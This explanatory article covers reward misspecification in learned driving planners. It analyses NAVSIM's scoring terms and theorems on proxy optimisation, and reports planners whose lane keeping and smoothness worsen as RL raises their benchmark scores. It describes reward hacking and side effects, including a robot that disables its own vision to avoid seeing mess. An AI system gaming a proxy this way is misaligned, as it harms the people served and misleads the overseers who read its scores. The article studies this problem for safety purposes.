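# Unstated objectives in learned driving: how a policy gives up comfort and lane keeping while its score rises

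## What is a driving policy asked to do, and what is left unsaid?

A driving policy is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a car observes (camera images, its own speed, a route instruction) into a planned path or a control command. Engineers train it by choosing a score meant to measure good driving and letting an algorithm adjust the policy to raise that score. No score includes everything people want from a drive, so qualities it omits, such as a smooth ride or a steady position in the lane, can get worse as it rises. This mismatch between what the algorithm optimises and what its designers want is called reward misspecification.

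NAVSIM, a public benchmark for driving planners, can give the same score to a smooth left turn and a rough one. Suppose two plans for a left turn at an ordinary junction both cover the next four seconds, keep clear of every other vehicle, stay on the road and get equally far. In the smooth plan, the car slows early and follows one even arc. In the rough plan, it brakes late and hard, cuts towards the inside of the turn and then steers back out. A passenger would complain about the rough plan, but the two plans score the same if its braking and steering stay just inside the benchmark's fixed limits. If each makes 90 per cent of the progress that NAVSIM treats as attainable, each scores 0.958 out of 1. The example is hypothetical, but the scores follow directly from the scoring rules.

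The policy in this example is a planner, which outputs a trajectory for the next few seconds that a controller then follows. Engineers can train a planner by imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce recorded human driving, or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and an algorithm reinforces those that earn a higher numerical reward. Many projects combine the two. The quantity engineers optimise, such as a reward, an imitation loss or a benchmark score, is a proxy objective, and any difference between it and what people want from the drive is a specification gap.

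An open-loop test scores one plan that the policy makes for a recorded situation. In a closed-loop test, the policy keeps driving and its actions affect the situations it faces next, so a small early drift can grow into a large one.

Passengers want to arrive without crashing, breaking the law, or being thrown about. They also want the car to hold a steady position in its lane. Other people on the road want to be able to predict what the car will do next.

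Arrival is the easiest of these to measure, as distance covered along the route. Collisions are nearly as easy in simulation, where the software knows the outline of every object. Legality is harder to measure reliably. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, tried a traffic-light check but dropped it because errors in the light labels kept flagging human drivers for violations they hadn't committed. Comfort and lane position can be measured precisely, but it is much less clear that the measurements capture what a passenger minds. Neither version of the NAVSIM score has a separate term for predictability to others.

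### Measuring comfort and lane position

Comfort measures are based on how the car moves. Passengers feel acceleration as a push from the seat or the belt. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, felt as a lurch when the car brakes suddenly. Yaw rate is how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the six quantities that NAVSIM checks: longitudinal acceleration, lateral acceleration, total jerk, longitudinal jerk, yaw rate and yaw acceleration. The plan passes if all six stay within fixed bounds at every tenth of a second, and fails otherwise. The bounds come from nuPlan, the driving dataset and simulator that NAVSIM builds on, and were derived from human driving.

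Other software sets different limits. In ALF, a reinforcement-learning library, the limit for harsh braking in a hand-written comfort reward depends only on the kind of road. It is 3.0 m/s² on slower roads and 1.2 m/s² on fast ones, where a comment in the code describes that level as noticeable and uncomfortable.

The raw measurement for lane keeping is the sideways distance between the middle of the car and the nearest lane centreline. Turning it into a score is harder, because a good driver often leaves the centreline to get round a parked van, change lanes or take a sensible line through a junction. Penalising every departure would teach a planner to wait behind the parked van. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), which added lane keeping to a NAVSIM-style score, penalised any momentary deviation.

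The later definition, in *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), is looser. It counts a violation only if the car stays more than 0.5 m from the centreline for more than two continuous seconds, and it excludes intersections. It is meant to penalise lingering between two lanes and abandoning a lane change partway, while allowing decisive lane changes.

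### The two NAVSIM scores

*NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a compromise between open and closed loop. A planner sees real sensor data from one recorded moment and commits to a four-second trajectory. The simulator never consults it again. A controller and a simple vehicle model, together the execution layer, turn the requested trajectory into motion, while the other road users replay what they did in the recording. The scorer grades the resulting motion, not the line the planner drew. (Some papers call these closed-loop metrics, because a simulator produces them, but the planner itself gets no feedback.)

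The first NAVSIM score is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collision) and DAC (drivable area compliance) multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that hits a pedestrian or puts one corner of the car off the road scores zero, however gentle it is. The bracket is a weighted mean of time to collision, ego progress and comfort. Because these terms are added, a planner can compromise among them, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out, for example between comfort and progress.

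The second version of the benchmark came with Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, and uses the Extended PDMS, or EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

| Term | What the scorer checks | Values | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | No collision that counts as the car's own fault; half marks for hitting a static object such as a cone | 0, ½, 1 | gate | gate |
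| DAC, drivable area | Every corner of the car stays on lanes, intersections or parking areas | 0, 1 | gate | gate |
| DDC, driving direction | Distance driven against traffic in any one second: under 2 m passes, 6 m or more fails | 0, ½, 1 | none | gate |
| TLC, traffic lights | The car never enters a zone that a red light closes | 0, 1 | none | gate |
| TTC, time to collision | At constant speed and heading, the car would hit nothing within 0.9 s | 0, 1 | 5 | 5 |
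| EP, ego progress | Distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner found safely attainable | 0 to 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C, comfort | The six motion quantities stay within bounds | 0, 1 | 2 | none |
| HC, history comfort | The same check, with 1.5 s of past motion in front of the plan | 0, 1 | none | 2 |
| EC, extended comfort | Two consecutive plans request similar motion | 0, 1 | none | 2 |
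| LK, lane keeping | No offset above 0.5 m for more than 2 s, outside intersections | 0, 1 | none | 2 |

The two comfort terms of EPDMS address a gap in C, which checks the four planned seconds in isolation. A smooth plan can still begin with a jolt if its initial acceleration or turning rate differs from the car's current one. For history comfort, the scorer therefore puts the last 1.5 seconds of the human driver's motion before the plan and runs the six-quantity check across the join.

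Extended comfort deals with planners that change their minds. The scorer takes the plan made at one time step and the plan made at the next, lays them over the period they share, and computes for each signal the root-mean-square difference

d = √( (1/T) Σ (current − previous)² )

where the sum runs over the T shared moments. The planner passes if d stays below 0.7 m/s² for acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ for jerk, 0.1 rad/s for yaw rate and 0.1 rad/s² for yaw acceleration. For the first frame of a scene there is no earlier plan to compare with, so the term drops out and the divisor becomes 14.

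EPDMS also applies a human-reference filter to every term. If the human driver in the recording fails a check, every planner gets full marks on that check in that scene; otherwise the planner's own result counts. Cao and colleagues give good reasons for the filter. In one scene, a truck hid the traffic light, the dataset wrongly recorded it as red, and the human seemed to run it. In another, a driver made a safe, tight turn past a stationary car and failed the time-to-collision check. But the filter can also excuse bad driving. If the human spent three seconds off-centre to pass a parked van, the lane-keeping check is off for all plans, including one that wanders for no reason. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter risks missing real failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

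The test also changed. A planner first faces the recorded scene, then a set of computer-rendered scenes that start from nearby positions, as if the car had drifted a little. The scenes closest to where its first plan ended count most, and the final score is the product of the two stage scores. Other vehicles now react to the car. Over 83 planners, the two-stage score correlated at 0.89 with a full closed-loop score, against 0.83 for a single stage. That is decent support for the method, but the closed-loop simulator could not compute the metrics for traffic lights, lane keeping or extended comfort, so the comparison excluded all three and the correlation is no evidence about lane keeping.

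Published EPDMS scores are not always comparable. *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.8 PDMS and 90.9 EPDMS, both out of 100. Its PDMS is close to the 94.8 that human drivers scored in the original paper. Its EPDMS comes from a single-stage test, a use of the metric that Cao and colleagues discourage. On the official two-stage leaderboard, which has harder scenes, the best EPDMS in March 2026 was 56.6. *DriveFuture* (2026) separately marks EPDMS values that predate a fix to the human filter.

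*S2Planner* (2026) warns that a reader cannot calculate a policy's total score from a table of its average scores on each term. Applying the PDMS formula to the averages for TransFuser, a standard baseline, gives 80.1, but its actual score is 84.0, because failures on different terms tend to occur in the same scenes.

### Four kinds of gap

An objective is most plainly unstated when the score has no term for it. PDMS has no terms for lane position, traffic lights, stop signs or fuel use. A wrong-way driving measure was later collected in the background but did not affect the score. EPDMS adds several of the missing terms but still has none for speed limits. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes the official metrics of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, as a driving score and a success rate, with comfort reported alongside. A team that tunes its planner to the two official metrics is therefore not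 tuning it for comfort.

A score can also include a term but give it the wrong weight. In PDMS, a complete failure on comfort lowers the score by 2/12, and raising progress from 0.5 to 0.9 adds the same amount. In EPDMS, the same gain in progress offsets a complete failure on lane keeping or on either of the two comfort terms. A passenger might not choose that trade-off. The PDMS weights came from the cost function of an existing planner and an earlier competition. Cao and colleagues set the weights for lane keeping and extended comfort to 2 because they considered these terms harder to satisfy and less critical, which is a defensible judgement.

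*NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in its 2024 challenge kept their places when the weights were made equal. This is limited evidence that the ranking is robust to the choice of weights. Progress and time to collision already had equal weights, so the change only increased comfort's share of the score, and every agent in the paper's main comparison scored at least 99.8 out of 100 on comfort. Giving more weight to a term on which nearly all agents score close to the maximum will rarely change their order.

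A score can also include a term for the right quality but compute something else. The old comfort term is the clearest case. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of its surroundings, picks its trajectories with the scoring function from which PDMS takes its name. It topped the March 2026 leaderboard with the 56.6 mentioned above. But on extended comfort it passed only 36.0 per cent of the recorded scenes and 29.7 per cent of the rendered ones, about half the rate of a baseline that just holds its speed and direction. Cao and colleagues call this a trade-off that earlier benchmarks overlooked. PDM-Closed is not a learned policy, so its results are not evidence about training, but they do show that a planner can score very well overall while its successive plans are inconsistent.

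The last kind of gap comes from thresholds, which can score different driving the same. The lane-keeping rule gives the same mark to a car on the centreline and to one that runs 0.45 m to the side for the whole four seconds. A car could also weave a metre to the left and right of the centreline every four seconds and pass, since it would exceed half a metre for only 1.3 seconds at a time. Only the comfort terms could penalise this weaving, and they have thresholds too. Li and colleagues found the original comfort check so lenient that it passed almost all trajectories, so they used history comfort instead to test whether their planner could be steered towards a smoother ride.

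The two plans at the junction can still get the same score under EPDMS. Lane keeping does not apply inside the intersection. The rough plan can pass history comfort if it stays within the bounds, and a planner that brakes late in a consistent way can also pass extended comfort.

The gaps in these scores matter mainly because teams train planners on them. A planner trained on a score can change any behavior the score leaves out without being penalized. The scores are also used outside research papers. *EPDMS Metrics* documents a version adapted for the evaluation tools of Autoware, an open-source self-driving software project.

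A loss in quality is silent when the score that people optimise and report rises or stays level. The loss may never enter the score if the score has no term for that quality, measures it wrongly or sets a lenient threshold. If the term has a low weight, the loss does enter the score, but a gain elsewhere offsets it. Whether readers notice a loss also depends on what a team publishes. Training on a benchmark score can produce a fall in lane keeping from, say, 96 to 90. Most NAVSIM papers print the individual terms beside the total, so readers can see such a fall unless they look only at the total. But when a ride goes from gentle to barely within the comfort limits, neither the total nor the comfort term changes.

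## Why would pursuing the stated goals make the unstated ones worse?

A planner could drive smoothly even if its score didn't reward smoothness. Training for a higher score makes the ride rougher mainly when rougher driving increases something the score does count, such as progress. This can happen even though no term in the score rewards roughness.

This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the slogan to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularized. The slogan includes no conditions, but some targets do little harm and others do a great deal, and a single driving manoeuvre can show why.

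### A lane change in numbers

A car holds its forward speed and moves one lane to the left, a sideways distance w of 3.5 m, in a time T. Suppose its sideways acceleration follows one full sine wave: the car accelerates left for the first half of the manoeuvre and right for the second, and ends up travelling straight in the new lane. Integrating the acceleration twice, and requiring the car to cover exactly w, gives

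peak acceleration = 2πw / T²

peak jerk = 4π²w / T³

In this example, a five-second lane change has a peak acceleration of 0.88 m/s² and a peak jerk of 1.1 m/s³. Halving the time multiplies the acceleration by four and the jerk by eight. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real planner, but any car that must cover the same distance in less time faces the same kind of trade-off.

Suppose passengers like the five-second version best, because they want to get the manoeuvre over with but dislike being thrown about. One simple way to write this down is as a cost that they would like to keep low:

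cost = T + λ × (peak jerk)²

The number λ sets the weight of jerk relative to time. The cost is lowest where T⁷ = 6λ(4π²w)², so five seconds is best if λ is 0.68. Squaring the jerk is an assumption, and it gives violent manoeuvres extremely high costs, so the order of the costs below is more meaningful than their size.

### Leaving an attribute out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an objective omits something people care about. In its model, L attributes describe the state of the world, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and people's utility U(s) rises strictly with every attribute. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also rises strictly with every attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, bᵢ.

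The designer gives the agent a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those J. The agent then changes the state step by step and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go. It can use any algorithm to do this.

The lane change fits the model, with quickness (−T) and smoothness (minus the peak jerk) as its two attributes. The constraint function is C = 4π²w/T³ − peak jerk, which rises as the manoeuvre gets quicker and as it gets smoother. Smoothness has a minimum because the tyres have limited grip. Suppose they slide at a lateral acceleration of 7 m/s².

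Theorem 1 covers the case in which the optimisation settles at some state s*. Every attribute k that the proxy leaves out then ends at its minimum:

s*ₖ = bₖ

Suppose the optimisation settled at a state s* where some omitted attribute was above its floor. The agent could lower that attribute slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state would still satisfy the constraint and would have a higher proxy value, so s* was not the best state for the proxy and the optimisation could not have settled there.

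In the lane change, a policy rewarded only for speed keeps shortening T until the tyres reach their limit of 7 m/s², at about 1.8 seconds. Peak jerk is then about 25 m/s³, more than twenty times its original value. Jerk rises because each increase allows a slightly faster lane change, even though the objective doesn't reward jerk itself.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this result is unsurprising and "may not even be suboptimal", since the omitted quality may be perfectly acceptable at its minimum. The harm depends on how far that quality can fall. If the steering motor were too weak to produce more than 1.1 m/s³ of jerk, an objective that rewarded speed alone would still produce the five-second lane change that passengers want.

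### How bad it can get

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Take any level of utility u, however low, and consider all the states that are possible and that people value at u or more:

{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any u, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that, if the floor bₖ is below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower. Conversely, if optimisation always has this effect when the floor is low enough, the set is compact for every u.

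The first half of the proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy value. From that state, the agent can lower the omitted attribute a little and raise one that the proxy includes. This makes the proxy higher than anywhere in the set, so an agent that maximizes the proxy must leave the set, and every possible state outside it has a utility below u. The low floor is necessary because otherwise the agent might be unable to lower the omitted attribute any further.

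Compactness holds in a common situation, when each further gain in an attribute adds less utility or uses more room than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of room it uses under the constraint C, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). If utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the theorem's condition holds when every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, provided that C keeps rising at some minimum rate. In the lane change, for example, cutting the time from five seconds to four adds about 1 m/s³ of peak jerk, while cutting it from three to two adds about 12.

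Early gains can hide the harm to unstated goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the recommender optimised only the first two, overall utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. Optimising any two of the four eventually left people worse off than at the start.

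The lane change follows the same pattern if training starts from a hesitant planner that takes 10 seconds. Rewarding speed alone helps passengers at first, and their cost falls from 10.0 to 5.8 as the time drops to five seconds. With faster lane changes the cost rises again, and at about 3.6 seconds it is back to its starting level. A team that watched only the first half of training would conclude that speed was a good proxy.

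### Comfort as a side effect

AI safety researchers call this kind of harm a negative side effect. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. They argue that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment may implicitly give no weight to the others, and the agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use their model to prove this for the case where the vase is always in the way.

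Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from reward hacking, in which an agent finds an easy solution that satisfies the formal objective but defeats its purpose. Their example is a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it sees no mess. Under this distinction, the 1.8-second lane change is a side effect, because the objective rewarded speed and the car really is fast. Other researchers use "reward hacking" more broadly, for any case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results.

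Ride comfort differs in two ways from the vase that a robot breaks in Amodei and colleagues' example. First, one remedy they discuss is to penalise an agent for changing its environment, but a violent swerve can leave the road exactly as it was. Second, their main worry is that a designer can penalise breaking the vase but cannot list every object a robot might break. Driving engineers already know about jerk and lane position and usually include some measure of them. They are more likely to give a known quality too little weight, or to set its pass mark too low, than to forget it entirely.

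### Counting everything, with the wrong weights

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and considers the model too narrow because its proxies always leave attributes out. A proxy can also count every attribute and still be simpler than what people want.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade those attributes off at different rates than people would. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If the possible attribute values are bounded, some proxy of this kind can drive utility down to a level η or below exactly when some state on the frontier has utility η or below. Any point on the frontier, including the one people like least,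 is the best point for some such proxy.

In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers. Some proxies that increase with both still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Including an attribute in the proxy guarantees that the agent won't waste it, since the result always lies on the frontier, where more of one attribute means less of another. But the agent may still trade that attribute away.

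The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one. The lane change illustrates how large an error in the weight has to be to cause serious trouble. Suppose the engineers minimise T + λ × (peak jerk)² but set λ ten times too small, at 0.068. The lane change then takes 3.6 seconds instead of five, and the peak jerk is 2.7 times higher. Passengers would notice this, but it is a mild result for a tenfold error. The car would reach the limit of its tyres only if λ were about 1,400 times too small.

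This tolerance comes from squaring the jerk, which makes the penalty grow quickly as the manoeuvre gets rougher. If the penalty were proportional to jerk instead, and its weight were again ten times too small, the manoeuvre time would fall to 2.8 seconds and the jerk would be 5.6 times as high. A designer who is unsure of the right weight has a reason to choose a penalty that gets steeper as jerk increases.

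### Full marks for a rougher ride

A pass/fail comfort score deducts nothing until the car reaches the limit, so it gives the policy no reason to stay well below it. Autoware's documentation lists the NAVSIM comfort limit on total jerk as 8.37 m/s³. Suppose an objective rewards faster lane changes and gives full marks for comfort to any lane change below that limit. Optimizing for it shortens the lane change to about 2.55 seconds, which gets the same comfort score as a five-second lane change despite having 7.6 times the peak jerk.

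The argument behind Theorem 1 applies again, with the pass mark replacing the tyre limit as the floor. Jerk is the limit that matters here, because the peak sideways acceleration is about 3.4 m/s², well below the 4.89 m/s² that the same documentation allows, and the limits on turning would apply only at very low speeds. The pass mark still helps, because it keeps jerk to a third of what the tyres would permit.

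| What the objective rewards | Time T (s) | Peak acceleration (m/s²) | Peak jerk (m/s³) | Cost to passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet: hesitant planner before training | 10 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 10.0 |
| Speed and smoothness, correctly weighted | 5 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Speed and smoothness, with λ ten times too small | 3.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| Speed, with a pass mark for jerk | 2.55 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 50 |
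| Speed alone | 1.8 | 7.0 | 25 | 420 |

The lane-keeping rule in EPDMS can also favour a faster lane change. In this example, any lane change that takes longer than about 4.9 seconds breaks the rule's two-second limit on driving off-centre, so the lane change passengers prefer is right at the limit. Autoware's adaptation avoids the problem by suspending the check while the car is signalling and for one second before and after.

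Jerk is only a proxy for discomfort. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* studied how people judge brief pushes of different strength and duration. Discomfort rose with the size of the acceleration, but people found shorter pushes with higher jerk more comfortable. In the lane change, acceleration and jerk rise together, so the faster versions should still feel worse. But the roughly fourfold increase in acceleration in the pass-mark case may be a better guide to the added discomfort than the 7.6-fold increase in jerk.

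The choice of measure would matter more if the planner could also change the shape of the manoeuvre. Over the same five seconds, a triangular wave of acceleration has a peak jerk 19 per cent lower than the sine wave but a peak acceleration 27 per cent higher. If the objective penalised only peak jerk, the triangular wave would score better, so a term meant to protect comfort would lead to higher peak acceleration, which it omits.

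### When no loss follows

All of these results describe a planner that can no longer improve on one measure without getting worse on another. A poor planner that takes seven seconds to change lanes and wobbles on the way, with a peak jerk of 4 m/s³, can still become both quicker and smoother. NoRD, a learned planner covered in the next section, improved on nearly every measure at once. The theorems describe the end point of optimisation, so every measure can improve for long stretches of training before then.

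Some qualities also support each other. A planner that spots a queue early can both brake gently and lower its risk of a collision. A car that holds the middle of its lane has more room on both sides and makes fewer corrections. In such cases, training for safety can improve the ride even without a term for comfort in the objective.

The model assumes that C rises strictly with every attribute, so giving up some smoothness always allows more of some other attribute. This excludes a further case, in which a rougher ride gains nothing, such as when the car is already at the speed limit on an empty, straight road. Theorem 1 does not apply there, but the objective still gives the planner no reason to stay smooth. Whether it does will depend on its starting policy and on chance in training.

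Designers can also prevent the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy matches people's utility on the rest, each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. For a lane change, that would mean allowing no more jerk than before. This is hard to do when nobody has listed the qualities to hold constant.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy as the agent works. At each step, the designer includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that people would gain most from improving. Small steps then improve utility, provided that the agent is efficient and gives up an omitted attribute only where this helps the proxy. Without that assumption, the agent might destroy a great deal for almost no gain, and the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to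 the best possible state, but the designer must be able to hold attributes fixed, and people must repeatedly judge which ones matter most.

A statistical approach gives another condition. Majka and El-Mhamdi write a score as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the error in the score. They represent stronger optimisation by looking only at cases whose score exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal among the selected cases keeps growing:

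E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. If the goal has four times the variance of the error and the two are independent, about 80 per cent of a very high score comes from the goal and the rest from error. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. Among the highest-scoring cases, the score becomes a poor guide to which is better, but selecting for a high score still produces better results.

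The outcome changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning it occasionally takes extreme values. The highest scores then come mostly from large errors. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and raising the threshold drives the goal towards its minimum. Driving scores such as PDMS cannot exceed 1, so these limits do not apply to them exactly. A team should still examine the scoring errors in its highest-scoring drives, because a score that is accurate on average can be wrong for those drives.

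### Could a proxy be safe by design?

It would be convenient to have a proxy that a team could optimise without checking the results. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. Let V₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect according to what people want, and V₂(π) the total according to the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

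V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

A proxy can sometimes omit things safely. For example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because neglecting the kitchen can at worst cancel out the gain from one other room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, an omission is safe if the omitted things together are worth no more than any single thing included.

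Driving rarely meets that condition, because progress comes in tiny amounts. To meet it, saving a hundredth of a second would have to matter more to passengers than any difference in comfort. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar general result. If the available policies include an open set, meaning that a policy can change slightly in every direction, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all those policies identically or one function gives every policy the same value.

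The result is so restrictive because a policy's value is linear in how often it takes each action in each situation. Let F(s, a) be this frequency for action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all situations and actions, where R is the reward. Plotted against these frequencies, the value under each reward function is a plane with a constant slope. If two planes slope in even slightly different directions, some small change in the policy raises one value and lowers the other, and every open set of policies allows such a change. This still holds if we consider only policies close to the best, or only policies that act almost without randomness, because both sets contain open sets.

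A finite list of policies may not include the step that would raise the score while making the driving worse. Skalse and colleagues showed that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for such a list, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on a single line. This result offers limited reassurance for driving, because training adjusts a network's behaviour in very small steps. The theorems also assume a finite number of situations and actions, so they apply to real roads only by analogy.

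The result is general, but it is weak evidence that any particular planner will get worse. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and training is very unlikely to reach them. The definition also counts excellent policies with low proxy scores, which an optimiser would probably never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

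*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares the trained policy with a reference policy. The proxy must correlate, under the reference policy, with what people want. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it is worse for people than the reference policy.

In the lane-change example, the hesitant 10-second planner can serve as the reference. Rewarding speed alone counts as hacking under this definition, and so does rewarding speed with a pass mark for jerk, because both give passengers a higher cost than the reference does. Setting λ ten times too small does not count, because the cost falls slightly, from 10.0 to 9.6, but peak jerk rises to about 21 times the reference value. A planner can therefore pass a reasonable test for reward hacking, and be better overall than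 the one it replaced, while giving a much rougher ride.

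## What happens to lane keeping and comfort when a planner is trained on a benchmark score?

In their preprint *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested several published planners before and after training on a benchmark score, measuring qualities that the score omits. In four of the five comparisons below, the benchmark score rose and lane keeping got worse. In the fifth, both improved.

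### How the comparison works

Several teams have released two versions of the same planner, one trained by imitation and one trained further with reinforcement learning (RL). Zhu and colleagues ran both versions of each planner, without retraining them, on the same 12,146 recorded scenes from NAVSIM's standard test set. ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD each use the same network architecture in both versions, so the extra training is the main difference. The DiffusionDrive comparison is less controlled, because version 1 was trained by imitation and version 2 by RL, but other changes between the releases may also contribute to the results.

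Both versions face the same scenes, so Zhu and colleagues subtracted one result from the other in each scene and averaged the differences. To see how much the average depends on the choice of scenes, they recalculated it on 2,000 random samples of the scenes, with repeats allowed, and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as a bootstrap interval. Because scenes from the same drive resemble each other, they then repeated the process by sampling whole drives. They count a change as supported only if both intervals are entirely above zero or both entirely below it, and the change is also significant in a separate test corrected for the number of tests.

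The PDMS figures come from the official scoring code. For EPDMS, Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans but left out extended comfort, which requires two consecutive plans. Lane keeping is pass or fail, so its average is the share of scenes the planner passed.

They also measured something that neither benchmark scores, the heading jitter of the requested path. A plan consists of eight points half a second apart. If θᵢ is the direction of travel between one point and the next, then

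jitter = Σ |θᵢ₊₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁|

A straight line has zero jitter, and so does a steady arc at constant speed, because the direction changes by the same amount at each step. A plan that weaves from side to side has high jitter.

| Planner (imitation → RL) | PDMS | EPDMS | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.834 → 0.854 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
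| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.842 → 0.859 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.854 → 0.873 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.852 → 0.855 (not supported) | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.715 → 0.812 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

ReCogDrive-2B has the largest fall in lane keeping. Its failure rate rises from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent, or about one extra failure in every 17 scenes. That leaves its lane keeping barely above the 0.792 of a simple baseline that has no camera and plans from the car's own state. The larger ReCogDrive-8B loses less than half as much. (The 2B and 8B in the names are the approximate sizes of the models, in billions of parameters.)

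Lane keeping can also get worse without RL. Zhu and colleagues tested two versions of the planner GTRS-Dense, one trained on expert driving and the other trained to predict benchmark scores. The second version's PDMS is 0.010 higher and its lane-keeping rate is 0.009 lower. Its history comfort improves, though, and the results don't support a change in jitter.

These pass rates are lower than in many published tables. For example, *DriveFine* (Dang, Ang and colleagues, 2026) lists 96.8 per cent for DiffusionDrive, against 86.0 here. A likely reason is that the human-reference filter in EPDMS gives planners full marks wherever the human driver also failed. The changes between versions are therefore more informative than the absolute levels.

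### What each team rewarded

ReCogDrive combines a vision-language model, which processes camera images and text, with a diffusion planner, which turns random noise into a trajectory in a series of small corrections. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, first train the planner to imitate human drivers. For each scene, they then sample a group of trajectories, run each through the NAVSIM simulator and use its PDMS as the reward. The algorithm makes a trajectory more or less likely according to its advantage:

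advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Lane keeping and agreement between consecutive plans affect the advantage only if they happen to change a term that PDMS includes.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Suppose a group contains two safe plans, and one makes slightly more progress. Their advantages are +1 and −1 whether their scores differ by 0.5 or by 0.0005. A wobbly plan that makes a thousandth more progress than a smooth one is therefore reinforced as strongly as a plan that avoids a crash. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related problem. Scenes in which some plans are dangerous are rare, and after this division their advantages are about the same size as those in the many scenes where every plan is safe and little is at stake. The paper's concern is safety, but the same division also lets tiny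 gains in progress strongly affect the ride.

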